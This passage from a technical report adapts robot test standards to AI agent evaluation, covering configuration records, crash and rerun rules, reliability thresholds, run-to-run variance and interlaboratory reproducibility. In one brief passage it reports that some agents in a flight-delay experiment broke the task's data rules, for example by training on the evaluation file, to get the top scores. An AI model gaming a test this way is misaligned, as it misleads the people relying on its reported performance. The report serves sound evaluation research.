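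Robot testers can measure both kinds of performance, first with the expert and then with the buyer's own operators. Agent testers could likewise report the score in an ordinary scaffold as a percentage of the best known score. In the SWE-bench Pro figures above, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9 in the common scaffold and 55.4 in Claude Code, so it reaches about 83% of its Claude Code score in the common scaffold. Testers should date the best score, because someone may later find a better scaffold.

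### A minimum configuration record

Official guidance on recording an agent's configuration is still limited. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent evaluations because they raise further issues, including the design of scaffolds and sandboxes.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest a "Harness Card" that describes the scaffold under seven headings, including tools, context and verification. Zhu, Sun and colleagues also ask for the candidate boundary, the versions of the test and grader, and any known limits on comparison. The record below combines these lists with the robot rules and, like F45's practices for recording a test set-up, leaves the choices to the tester.

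| Item | What to record for an agent | Robot counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unique configuration name, dates of the trial, and whether the score is for a model or a system | Make, model and configuration name |
| Model | Exact version and provider; numerical precision and serving software, if known | Chassis and major parts |
| Settings | Reasoning level, sampling settings and output limits | Radio power and frequency |
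| Scaffold | Version, full prompts, memory, rules for retrying and stopping, and any helper models | Control station and automatic functions |
| Tools | Each tool, the description the model sees, and its permissions | Tools and payloads |
| Budget | Limits on steps, time, tokens and money, and the amounts used | Batteries and supplies |
| Human help | Every hint, approval or restart during a repetition | Share of time the operator intervenes |
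| Elicitation | Who tuned the scaffold, on which tasks, and how many versions they tried | The developer's expert operator |
| Test | Versions of the tasks, environment and grader | Apparatus and its settings |

A change to any item except the dates and the amounts used creates a new configuration, and a change during a trial should invalidate that trial. But repeating a whole suite after every prompt edit would be expensive, and many edits probably have no effect. Testers could follow NIST's procedure for robots that return for testing and first rerun a sample of tasks from each part of the suite. They would repeat the rest if the scores moved by more than the usual variation between runs.

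Companies that do not want to publish their prompts could publish a hash of each one instead. An outsider with access to two runs could then confirm that both used the same prompt. A provider could also publish a hash of a model's weights, but customers who reach the model only over the internet would still have to trust that those weights produced the answers.

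## What counts as a failure, and how many runs does a result need?

Two laboratories can test the same robot configuration on identical courses and report different scores if one counts a stuck robot as a failure and the other frees it and continues the test. They can also reach different conclusions if one stops after five repetitions and the other after thirty. Robot standards have written rules for both choices. Agent testers make the same two choices, and these can change which agent ranks higher.

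### Faults, resets and pauses

ASTM International's ramp standard, E2826, lists possible faults in advance, including outside help, damage to the apparatus and leaving the course. A helper may hold a belay, a rope that keeps the robot from falling, but tightening it to save the robot counts as outside help. The administrator therefore doesn't have to guess whether the robot would have recovered by itself.

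Under NIST's guide, a fault doesn't have to end the trial. The operator of a stuck robot can call a Field Maintenance Reset, return the robot to the start and spend up to ten minutes on repairs. Because the reset simulates a repair in the field, the team may use the tools in its configuration record but no spare parts except items such as tape and cable ties. The administrator records the symptom, the remedy, the tools and the time. A trial of 30 repetitions can include up to three of these resets.

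If the problem lies in the test, for example a broken camera beside the course, the administrator calls an administrative pause. The clock stops and the robot is not penalized. A sample form for the stair test records three failures: the right track came off in repetition 7, the robot flipped over in repetition 13, and its camera fell off in repetition 28. The form also records a pause in repetition 22, when the staff replaced the belay rope, and the robot still got credit for that repetition.

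The administrator has to find the cause of a problem as well as the broken part, because a barrier that falls over by itself calls for a pause, while one that the robot knocks down may be a fault. The guide's text also conflicts with its repair form. Under the text, a trial can continue after a reset, but under the form, it ends whenever the operator leaves the station to inspect or fix the robot, even to change a battery. A laboratory that followed the form would have stopped the sample trial at repetition 7.

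### When a sandbox crashes

An agent's sandbox can crash because the host machine failed or because the agent filled its memory. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) had to separate these cases in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, where they trained agents by rewarding successful attempts. Their system allowed up to three retries and ignored attempts spoiled by temporary sandbox or network problems. An agent that ran out of time or memory, or gave a command the software could not read, got a reward of zero. This resembles NIST's distinction between pauses and faults.

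How testers score unfinished attempts can reverse a comparison. Raoof and colleagues tested one model before and after training on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with three repetitions each. When they counted crashes and timeouts as failures, its score rose from 0.19 to 0.33. When they counted only attempts that produced a score, it fell from 0.652 to 0.541, which would suggest that training made the model worse. These figures imply that the model finished about 29% of its attempts before training and 61% afterwards. The additional finished attempts were on harder tasks, which lowered the average.

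Rerunning crashed attempts causes the same problem if the agent caused some of the crashes. An agent that often starts very large builds will crash more containers than a careful one, and rerunning those attempts hides that weakness. Testers could allow a rerun only when a log from outside the sandbox shows that the host or network failed. They could also publish the number of reruns and recalculate the scores with each rerun counted as a failure, to see whether the choice of rule affects the ranking.

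Small infrastructure faults can instead become part of the test. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) injected failed requests, login errors and faulty tool calls with a probability of 20%, and compared accuracy with and without them. Most of the 15 models coped well. Agents also meet failed requests in ordinary use, so there is a good case for expecting them to handle a brief network error, and for rerunning a test only after an event that no agent could survive, such as the loss of the whole sandbox.

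### The 80/80 rule

NIST's target for a trial is 80% reliability with 80% confidence. Reliability is the share of repetitions that the robot would complete in the long run. Confidence describes the procedure: a robot whose reliability is below 80% should pass no more than 20% of the time. On its first trial with a given apparatus setting, the robot passes if it has:

- no failures in 10 repetitions,
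- no more than 1 failure in 20, or
- no more than 3 failures in 30.

After ten repetitions without a failure, the administrator may stop and move on to a harder setting. Short trials let a reliable robot complete 20 to 30 test methods within a week.

Ten successes in ten repetitions give a lower bound of about 0.85 on a robot's reliability, with 80% confidence. This assumes that every repetition succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of ten successes in a row is then *p*¹⁰, which equals 0.2 when *p* = 0.2^(1/10), or about 0.85. A less reliable robot would succeed ten times in a row less than 20% of the time.

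The calculations for the other two bounds also have to include the permitted failures. For one failure in 20, the equation is *p*²⁰ + 20*p*¹⁹(1 − *p*) = 0.2, which gives *p* as about 0.86. For three in 30, adding the chances of zero, one, two and three failures, setting the total to 0.2 and solving for *p* gives about 0.82.

All three bounds are above 0.80, so the rule looks stricter than its target. But the robot gets three chances to pass, and the chances add up:

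- **At 10 repetitions:** *p*¹⁰.
- **At 20:** one failure in the first ten and none in the next ten, or 10*p*¹⁹(1 − *p*).
- **At 30:** 145*p*²⁸(1 − *p*)² + 2,470*p*²⁷(1 − *p*)³. The numbers 145 and 2,470 count the ways to place two or three failures so that the robot misses both earlier chances.

For a robot that truly succeeds 80% of the time, these come to 0.107, 0.029 and 0.059, or 19.5% in total. The table gives the same calculation for other robots, in percent. The pass rates are this report's calculation, not NIST's, and assume that the administrator stops at the first opportunity. Rounding affects some totals.

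| True success rate | Passes at 10 | Passes at 20 | Passes at 30 | Passes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| 80 | 10.7 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 19.5 |
| 85 | 19.7 | 6.8 | 13.8 | 40.3 |
| 90 | 34.9 | 13.5 | 22.0 | 70.3 |
| 95 | 59.9 | 18.9 | 16.4 | 95.1 |

The rule as a whole therefore meets its target almost exactly, because each threshold is strict enough to make up for the extra chances to pass. This may also explain why the sample form gives the target as "80% / 85%". A robot that succeeds 80% of the time meets any single threshold at most 12.3% of the time, which would justify 85% confidence for one threshold but not for all three together.

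Under this rule, a robot that succeeds on 90% of attempts, well above the target, still fails about three trials in ten. A failed trial is therefore weak evidence that a robot is unreliable. Longer trials would distinguish an 80% robot from a 90% one more clearly, but they would take up more of the week.

A passing robot's chance of succeeding again depends partly on the quality of the robots that enter, so the calculation doesn't quite support Jacoff and colleagues' description of the result as confidence that the robot "can perform the next repetition". Suppose 90 of 100 robots succeed 75% of the time and the other ten succeed 95% of the time. About eight of the weaker robots would pass, along with nine or ten of the stronger ones, so almost half of the robots that passed would have a success rate below 80%.

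### The cost of another try

NIST lets a robot attempt a test as often as it takes to get a satisfactory result, but every trial after the first at a given setting must run to 30 repetitions. A robot with a true success rate of 80% passes a full-length trial 12.3% of the time. If it fails its first trial and takes up to two more, its chance of passing at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.195) × (1 − 0.123)² ≈ 0.38.

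Requiring full-length retries helps, since three trials under the shorter rule would give a 48% chance of a pass. But with ten further trials the chance would reach 78%, so a pass means little unless the reader knows how many attempts came before it. NIST's form records the trial number, and a pass on trial 3 deserves less trust than a pass on trial 1. Publishing the failures from all the trials together would be better still. If the developer has repaired the robot between trials, the new trial tests a different configuration, and the earlier failures apply to the old one.

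### How much do identical agent runs differ?

For agents, a "run" usually means one attempt at every task in a suite. Bjarnason and colleagues note that most papers report the score from a single run. To find out how much scores vary between runs, they tested three models in two scaffolds and at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. They ran each combination ten times on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

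The spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points mentioned earlier is the gap between an agent's best and worst runs out of ten. For example, one agent's scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. Papers often present improvements of two or three points as progress, but a lucky run could produce a gain of that size.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next token, did not remove the variation. Small rounding differences in the model's calculations can still change a word, and each word affects those that follow. In one pair of attempts at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical. One attempt continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

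Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, testers need about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36, because the number of runs needed quadruples each time the difference is halved.

This explains why other studies recommend such different numbers. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) finds that five runs are enough, on average, to tell its configurations apart, although each score still has a wide margin of error. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) found that reliable comparisons would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each pairing of agent and model. They had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays and scored each program on a million flights the agents had not seen. Six pairings each did the task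 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the whole spread of 0.0095 between the six averages. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

A single task can also create a false lead. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 after one run of five tasks, mostly because of one task. After three repetitions, the lead fell to 0.0035, and its 95% confidence interval included zero.

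### Results that nobody publishes

A robot developer may skip a NIST test that does not suit its robot, or withhold the data from a failed trial. In either case, NIST prints the test form with "ABSTAINED" across it. The mark shows that the test was available and that the developer acknowledges the missing data. Developers can therefore try difficult tests and learn from them without publishing a failure. A buyer who considers the test essential should treat the robot as having failed it until the robot passes.

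The mark doesn't show whether the robot tried and failed or never tried, but it does make the gap visible. Most reports on AI models don't mark their gaps. When a report gives a model's scores on only a few suites, readers can't tell whether a missing suite was irrelevant, too expensive to run, or left out because the score was embarrassing.

Developers can also run one suite several times and report only the best score. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five runs will be about 1.7 points above the average, by this report's calculation. A rival that publishes its average would look worse even if its agent were identical.

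Choosing the highest score can also favour cheating. Ten of the 312 runs in the flight-delay experiment, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the file reserved for evaluation. Without these ten, the best score fell from 0.8293 to 0.7695. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka still see a good use for selection when a team wants one good program. The team can make three attempts, reject any that break the rules and keep the best of the rest. This reliably gave a better program than a single attempt, even though three attempts could not show which agent was better.

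Selecting which results to report does less harm when testers disclose it. Raoof and colleagues tested each rival model in a common scaffold and in its developers' preferred one, then reported the higher average. They built their own model for the common scaffold, so if anything the rule favoured its rivals.

To use an equivalent of the ABSTAINED mark for AI agents, evaluators would need a list of tests fixed in advance. For robots, the sponsor or buyer picks the tests, so everyone knows which forms should exist. AI developers usually choose their own tests, so when they skip one, there is no form to mark. A buyer or an evaluation institute could supply the list and print a blank row for every missing score.

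### Succeeding once or every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether you can rely on an agent for a particular task. Two other measures help. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each attempt independently has an 80% chance of succeeding, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, while pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

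Pass@k suits work in which failures do little harm and someone can recognise a success, such as writing a program that has good automatic tests. Pass^k suits work in which every failure does harm, such as issuing refunds or disposing of bombs. Pass^10 is the probability that ten runs all succeed, so meeting the first threshold of the 80/80 rule, ten successes out of ten, is a single observation of that event.

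Testers estimate both measures from a larger number of repetitions. If an agent succeeds in 7 of 10, there are 120 ways to choose three of the ten. All three succeeded in 35 of them, so the estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. At least one succeeded in 119 of them, so the estimate of pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. Cubing 0.7 instead gives 34% for pass^3. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average. They also warn that the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero when an agent fails every attempt. Ten failures in ten are still compatible with a success rate of up to 15%, by the same calculation that gave a lower limit of 85% for a robot that succeeded in all ten attempts.

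The table gives the measures for three agents, in percent. The first two agents are from the SWE-bench experiment. The third agent's measures are calculated from results that Aggarwal and colleagues report for OpenAI's Astra on 50 computer-use tasks, with only full credit counted as success.

| Agent | Pass^5 | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5 | 34.4 | 52.9 |
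| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1 | 63.5 | 76.2 |
| Astra, low effort | 80.0 | 86.8 | 90.0 |

Astra gave the same result in all five runs on 45 of the 50 tasks in its own suite. But the suites differ, so the last row does not prove that Astra is more consistent in general.

The first row also shows how much tasks differ in difficulty. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 would be 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others.

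Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of consistency directly. They ran each task five times, calculated (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of successes, and averaged the scores over the tasks. Five successes or five failures give a score of 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, so readers also need to see its accuracy. The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds half the time at random would average 0.2 with five runs per task, but close to 0 with many more.

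Consistency in this sense remained low across the models. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and how well a model's stated confidence predicts its success, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench, the customer-service test, and barely visible on GAIA, a test for general assistants. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

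Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the same research group, urges NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of its guidance instead of an optional setting to weigh against cost. Two agents may both have 80% accuracy, but one may always fail on the same fifth of the tasks while the other fails unpredictably. A company can give the first agent's problem tasks to a person, but it can't do the same for the second agent because it doesn't know which tasks will fail.

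### More runs or more tasks?

A tester with enough money for 400 attempts can give an agent 20 tasks 20 times each, or 400 tasks once each. The better choice depends on whether the tester wants to measure performance on the tasks in the suite or on all similar tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". Repeating the same 20 tasks can make an estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as the tester likes, but having only 20 tasks still limits the precision of an estimate of generalized accuracy.

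Milletarì and Kundu express this in a formula. With *M* tasks and *N* repetitions of each, the variance of the average score is

(τ² + *w*/*N*) / *M*,

where τ² measures how much the true success rate varies between tasks, and *w* is the average variance of a single attempt at a task. Repetitions reduce only the second term, while additional tasks reduce both.

The table applies the formula to four ways of dividing 400 attempts. It assumes success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so τ² is 1/12 and *w* is 1/6. The errors are standard errors in percentage points.

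| Tasks | Repetitions of each | Error for similar tasks | Error for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Using many tasks is better for estimating average performance on similar work. But one attempt per task can't show which tasks are unreliable or provide an estimate of pass^k. A few repetitions of many tasks are a reasonable compromise. The robot rule is at the other extreme, with up to 30 repetitions of one task. This makes sense when the question is whether a robot can reliably climb a standard staircase. NIST covers the variety of the job by using 20 to 30 different tests.

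A common mistake is to treat repeated attempts at the same tasks as independent evidence about new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 repetitions each. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave an error of 2.5 points when the correct figure was 7.3, which made the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

The simple formula overstates the error when the question is only about the same tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight repetitions of 128 coding tasks, in two sessions of 512 attempts. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved ten, leaving 35 with mixed results. The simple formula gave an error of 1.75 points for one session, while a calculation from the variation within tasks gave 1.01.

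The share of uncertain tasks depends on the agent and the suite. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of a mid-range model gave mixed results on 16 of 32 scenarios. The overall score still had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, so a steady average can hide many unreliable tasks.

AI 800-3 recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the two kinds of variation together. In a simple version, the log-odds of success equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the analyst treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. Keller and colleagues tested the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It often gave narrower margins of error than simpler methods but required more assumptions.

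The approach can also distinguish between results with the same average. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, a group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic questions. The models were more consistent when repeating the same word problem than when repeating the same logic question, but their performance varied more across the word problems. Both benchmarks tested question answering rather than agent tasks, but researchers have also applied related multilevel statistical models to agent evaluations.

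### Are the repetitions independent?

The 80/80 rule and the formulas above assume that repetitions are independent once the robot or agent and the task are fixed. A robot trial may break this assumption, because it usually takes 10 to 30 minutes and every repetition shares the same battery, temperature and operator. If a robot succeeds every time on half of all days and 60% of the time on the other days, its average is 80%. But it passes the rule about 50% of the time, instead of the 19.5% expected with independent repetitions, because it passes on every good day. Spreading the 30 repetitions over several days would make such a robot much easier to detect.

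Agents that run side by side may share a busy server or a faulty network, which can affect many of their results at once. Repeating the whole test in a separate session is one way to check for this. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, the agent solved 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 of 512 in the other. The difference of 1.17 percentage points is within the 1.44 points that independent repetitions would typically produce.

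When Raoof and colleagues evaluated one model twice, its scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most suites but by about 11 points on a suite of 50 financial tasks. They attribute the large gap to the small number of tasks, which may be right. But if each evaluation included their usual three repetitions per task, and the attempts were independent, the two scores should typically differ by less than 6 points. The suite also relied on outside search services, which could have changed between the two evaluations.

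Testers who compare two agents can alternate their runs, so that a slow server affects both, and repeat the comparison on different days. A mixed-effects model can then include the day as a source of variation. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes this method in defence testing, where analysts have only a few days of trials but want to know how a system will perform on other days. If more than one laboratory runs the test, the model could include the laboratory in the same way.

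## Do two laboratories get the same result?

If a laboratory makes the same error every time, repeating the test there won't reveal it. That takes a second laboratory, and measuring how much laboratories normally differ takes several. ASTM has had a procedure for measuring those differences since 1979, but robot testers and agent testers have published few comparisons between laboratories.

### The precision and bias statement

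Every ASTM test method must include a statement of precision and bias. If the committee supports the statement with numerical data, ASTM also requires a research report that includes the raw data and instructions and identifies the equipment and laboratories. The published standard gives the report's number, so readers can see whether the statement is based on data and ask for a copy of the report.

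According to ASTM's *Standard Practice for Use of the Terms Precision and Bias* (E177, 2014), a precision statement should show users how large a difference to expect between results from reasonably competent laboratories. It does not guarantee that every user can duplicate its figures.

E177 also requires the same operator for repeatability and different operators for reproducibility. It calls anything in between "intermediate precision", such as the agreement between one laboratory's results on different days. It warns that intermediate precision may reflect the laboratory more than the test method.

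A committee needs an accepted reference value to measure bias. This value may come from theory, from measurements by a national or international body, or from a joint experiment by several laboratories. Nobody has a reference value for how many laps a particular robot should complete, so the bias of a robot test is hard to establish. If a committee can estimate the direction or limits of the bias, ASTM wants the estimate included in the statement.

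Agent testers do have two reference values. A script that follows the reference solution should score 100%, and an agent that does nothing should score 0%. The do-nothing agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, so the benchmark had a bias of 38 points, at least for that agent. Neither value gives the true score of an agent that solves some tasks and fails others.

### How an interlaboratory study works

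ASTM's *Standard Practice for Conducting an Interlaboratory Study*, or E691, describes how to collect the data for a precision statement. Many laboratories receive portions of the same materials and test each one several times by the same written method. The "material" would be a robot configuration in a robot study and an agent in an agent study.

ASTM strongly recommends running a ruggedness test before the study, in which testers deliberately vary conditions such as temperature to find out which ones the method must control. Anthropic did this for a sandbox when it compared six resource settings. E177 adds a simple check of the instructions, in which an observer watches without comment while a competent operator who has never used the method tries to follow it. If the operator has any difficulty, the draft probably needs revision.

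Laboratories should then practise on one or two samples. According to E691, many studies have turned out "essentially worthless" because the participants did not know the method well enough.

ASTM recommends 30 or more laboratories for an interlaboratory study but accepts that this may be impractical. A study should start with at least eight, and the final precision statement must use results from at least six. The participants should be ordinary qualified laboratories, because including only the best ones would make the test look more precise than it is in normal use. Each laboratory usually produces three or four results for each of at least three materials. ASTM considers it more useful to add laboratories and materials than to add repeats.

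E691 covers tests that produce a single number. For pass-or-fail tests, ASTM suggests scoring each outcome as 1 or 0 and taking the average as the test result. For an agent, one test result could therefore be the success rate over a whole suite.

The analysis splits the variation in the results into two parts. For one material, with *n* results from each laboratory, the steps are:

- **Repeatability variance, s_r²:** calculate the variance of each laboratory's own results, then average these variances over the laboratories.
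- **Between-laboratory variance, s_L²:** calculate the variance of the laboratories' averages, s_m², and subtract the part that is due to chance: s_L² = s_m² − s_r²/*n*. If the answer is negative, use zero.
- **Reproducibility variance, s_R²:** add the two: s_R² = s_L² + s_r².

The square roots, s_r and s_R, are the repeatability and reproducibility standard deviations. Multiplying each by about 2.8 gives the repeatability limit, *r*, and the reproducibility limit, *R*. Two results obtained under the relevant conditions should differ by less than the limit about 95% of the time. The multiplier is 1.96 × √2, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, and the difference between two independent results has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single result.

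ASTM illustrates the method with eight laboratories that measured glucose in blood serum, three times per sample. For one sample, seven laboratories had averages between 132.5 and 136.6. The eighth reported 138.50, 148.30 and 135.69. With all eight included, the repeatability standard deviation (s_r) is 2.75 and the reproducibility standard deviation (s_R) is 3.48. Without the eighth, s_r would be 1.54.

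E691 therefore includes two statistics for finding unusual laboratories. The first, *h*, shows how far a laboratory's average lies from the others. The second, *k*, compares the scatter of its results with the pooled scatter. The eighth laboratory's *k* was 2.41, so its scatter was more than twice the pooled figure. The organisers should investigate such results before calculating the final precision.

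### A repeatable robot and a repeatable test

In robotics, "repeatability" can also mean a property of the robot. ISO 9283, the international standard for testing industrial arms, defines position repeatability as how closely an arm's positions agree when it returns to the same commanded position from the same direction. Pose repeatability covers position and orientation, with a separate figure for each.

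Under ISO 9283, the arm makes 30 visits. Testers find the centre of the 30 measured positions and the distance of each position from that centre. Position repeatability is then

RP = *l̄* + 3S,

where *l̄* is the average distance and S is the standard deviation of the distances. If the average is 0.008 mm and the standard deviation is 0.004 mm, RP is 0.020 mm. The formula does not include the distance from the centre to the commanded position, so an arm that always stops 1 mm off target can still have excellent repeatability.

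Robohub's *Measuring position repeatability of industrial robots* (2014) reports that manufacturers' brochures give position repeatability values between 0.010 and 0.100 mm. Ilian Bonev, the robotics professor who wrote the article, checked two of these values with a probe made of three digital indicators set at right angles. A FANUC arm averaged 0.020 mm, as specified, but reached 0.040 mm with its hand in some orientations. An ABB arm averaged 0.013 mm, against a specified 0.010 mm.

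Bonev judged that both manufacturers' specifications were correct. The test procedure did not exactly follow ISO 9283, which puts the test positions at the corners of a large cube. The standard also lets users choose which characteristics to test, and sets separate parameters for comparing robots (ISO, 1998). Two laboratories that both cite ISO 9283 may therefore have measured different things.

Bonev's figures describe the two arms. To find the precision of the test, several laboratories would have to measure the same arm and compare their values of RP. If they got 0.018, 0.020 and 0.025 mm, the spread would reflect differences between the laboratories as well as chance. Norton notes that the ISO procedure gives inconsistent results on humanoids, so a buyer could learn little from a single value of RP for one.

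A docking test for driverless vehicles from ASTM (2021) uses "repeatability" in a third way. Whoever requests the test sets "repeatability margins", the largest permitted distances between the vehicle and its goal. A vehicle that always stops 30 mm to the left of the goal would be highly repeatable in the ISO sense, but would fail every repetition with a 20 mm margin.

### What the robot standards report

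There is little public evidence about the reproducibility of robot tests. ASTM's *Standard Test Methods for Evaluating Ground Response Robot Capabilities* (2025) contains three tests of how well a robot can inspect objects, with one precision and bias section for all three. A 2026 ASTM standard on rotating objects is arranged the same way. ASTM's public descriptions of the two standards give no precision figures, and neither do its free previews of the ramp, docking and navigation tests. A buyer who wants them would have to consult the full standard and any research report it cites.

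The statistics in the previews describe the robot. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Navigation* (2021) has a table of how many repetitions a driverless vehicle must complete without a failure. Twenty-nine in a row show, with 95% confidence, that it succeeds at least 90% of the time, and 299 show that it succeeds at least 99% of the time. The table applies only if the test is the same everywhere. If a second site had a more slippery floor, the vehicle might fail there, and the 95% confidence would not cover that difference.

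The 2011 edition of the ramp standard described its approximate unit conversions as a way to keep down costs while "maintaining repeatability and reproducibility". The 2020 edition from ASTM International dropped that phrase.

NIST's claim that results from different places can be compared directly depends on a loose network of test sites. Some sites have NIST's full suite, and others run related tests. For example, the NERVE Center at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, which Norton co-directs, evaluates ground, aerial, aquatic and legged robots.

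NIST keeps its sites consistent mainly by copying the apparatus and having administrators check it before a trial. This shows whether the courses match, but not whether they produce the same scores. To calibrate the scores, testers could send one robot and one operator to every site. E177 allows laboratories to share a single test item if testing does not destroy it. But tracks wear down and operators improve with practice, so the order of the visits could affect the results. Repeating the test at the first site after the last visit would show how much the robot and operator had changed.

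NIST suggests that delivered robots should reach at least 80% of the original score, which is the closest thing to a reproducibility limit. But a score below that could be due to the robot, the test site or chance, and the threshold does not distinguish between these causes.

Norton also describes "local relative ranking", which Dasari and colleagues proposed in place of absolute scores for robot arms. Suppose laboratory A publishes a new method for controlling a robot arm. Laboratory B runs both A's method and its own on B's equipment and reports which does better, rather than trying to match A's score. Dasari and colleagues also proposed a way to combine such rankings from many laboratories.

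The approach suits software, which laboratories can share more easily than hardware. It also removes any error that affects both methods equally, such as a badly placed camera. But a ranking is not enough for a bomb squad that needs to know whether a robot will succeed 80% of the time.

### An invented example with four laboratories

The same formulas work for agents. Suppose four laboratories each run the same agent four times on the same suite and get these average percentage scores.

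| Laboratory | Average of four runs | Distance from the overall average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 61.0 | −0.25 |
| B | 63.5 | +2.25 |
| C | 58.0 | −3.25 |
| D | 62.5 | +1.25 |

The overall average is 61.25, and the variance of the four averages is 5.75. Suppose also that s_r, the scatter between runs in one laboratory, is 1.5 points. Then:

- s_L² = 5.75 − 1.5²/4 = 5.19, so s_L is about 2.3 points.
- s_R² = 5.19 + 2.25 = 7.44, so s_R is about 2.7 points.
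- The repeatability limit is 2.8 × 1.5, or about 4.2 points.
- The reproducibility limit is 2.8 × 2.7, or about 7.6 points.

The repeatability limit applies to two runs in the same laboratory under the same conditions. In its template for precision statements, ASTM has users judge two such results "not equivalent" if they differ by more than the limit. If laboratory A changes the agent's prompt and the score rises by 6 points, the change probably made a difference. A rise of 3 points could easily be chance, though the two versions may still differ by an amount too small to detect with two runs.

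The reproducibility limit applies to single runs in two different laboratories. If a developer reports 64% and an outside laboratory gets 58%, the gap of 6 points is within the limit of 7.6, so the outside laboratory has no good reason to accuse the developer of exaggerating. If it got 54%, the gap of 10 points would exceed the limit, and the two should look for a difference in their set-ups or in the agent. In about one in 20 pairs of sound results, the gap would exceed the limit by chance.

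Averaging over more runs helps much less between laboratories than within one, as the table shows.

| What is compared | Limit within one laboratory | Limit between two laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Single runs | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Averages of four runs | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Averages of very many runs | Close to 0 | 6.4 |

Most of the disagreement between these laboratories comes from s_L, which does not shrink when they repeat the test more often. To reduce s_L, they would have to find out why C scores lower than B, for instance by comparing their memory limits.

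Anyone who wants to know which of two agents is better should therefore test both in the same laboratory. An error that lowers both scores equally then cancels out, as it does in local relative ranking. But some errors affect one agent more than another, which could even reverse their ranking. For example, a tight memory limit lowers the score of an agent that installs large libraries more than that of one that writes its own code. Under E177, such interactions between the laboratory and the material are part of reproducibility.

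Four laboratories are also too few for a real precision statement. The 95% confidence interval for the true reproducibility limit runs from about 5 to 25 points, if s_r is treated as known and the laboratories' averages are assumed to follow a normal distribution. E177 warns that the 95% figure behind the limits is likely to be inaccurate with fewer than eight laboratories.

A study that followed E691 would also test at least one weak, one middling and one strong agent, and calculate separate limits for each. Scores near 0% or 100% have less room to vary than scores near 50%, so a limit measured on a middling agent may not fit a very strong one.

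### Who has repeated an agent test?

The international network of government AI institutes is the obvious group to run such a study. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States set it up in November 2024. Its third joint testing exercise, published in July 2025, involved agents. Singapore's institute led tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's led tests of cybersecurity. The participants focused on how to run such tests, so the exercise is more useful for guiding method than for measuring how closely laboratories agree.

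*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, does not cover agents but notes that many of its practices apply to them. It treats comparability in scoring separately from comparability in prompts. Evaluators should always score outputs with the same criteria and graders, but they may change the prompt from model to model to see each one's best performance. An interlaboratory study would have to keep both scoring and prompts the same across laboratories, because differences in prompts would otherwise look like differences between laboratories.

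The guidance also recommends comparing early results with scores published by the developer or others, and investigating "substantial discrepancies". A large gap may mean that the company hosting the model has reduced its numerical precision or limited how much text it can take in. Such comparisons are a sensible way to catch faults, but they have two weaknesses as a test of reproducibility.

The guidance doesn't define "substantial", which a reproducibility limit would do. It also suggests making the comparison on an exploratory set, which might contain only two to five items. A model with a true success rate of 60% will solve at least one of five items 99% of the time, and all five about 8% of the time. A set this small can reveal a broken installation but not a 10-point drop in the success rate.

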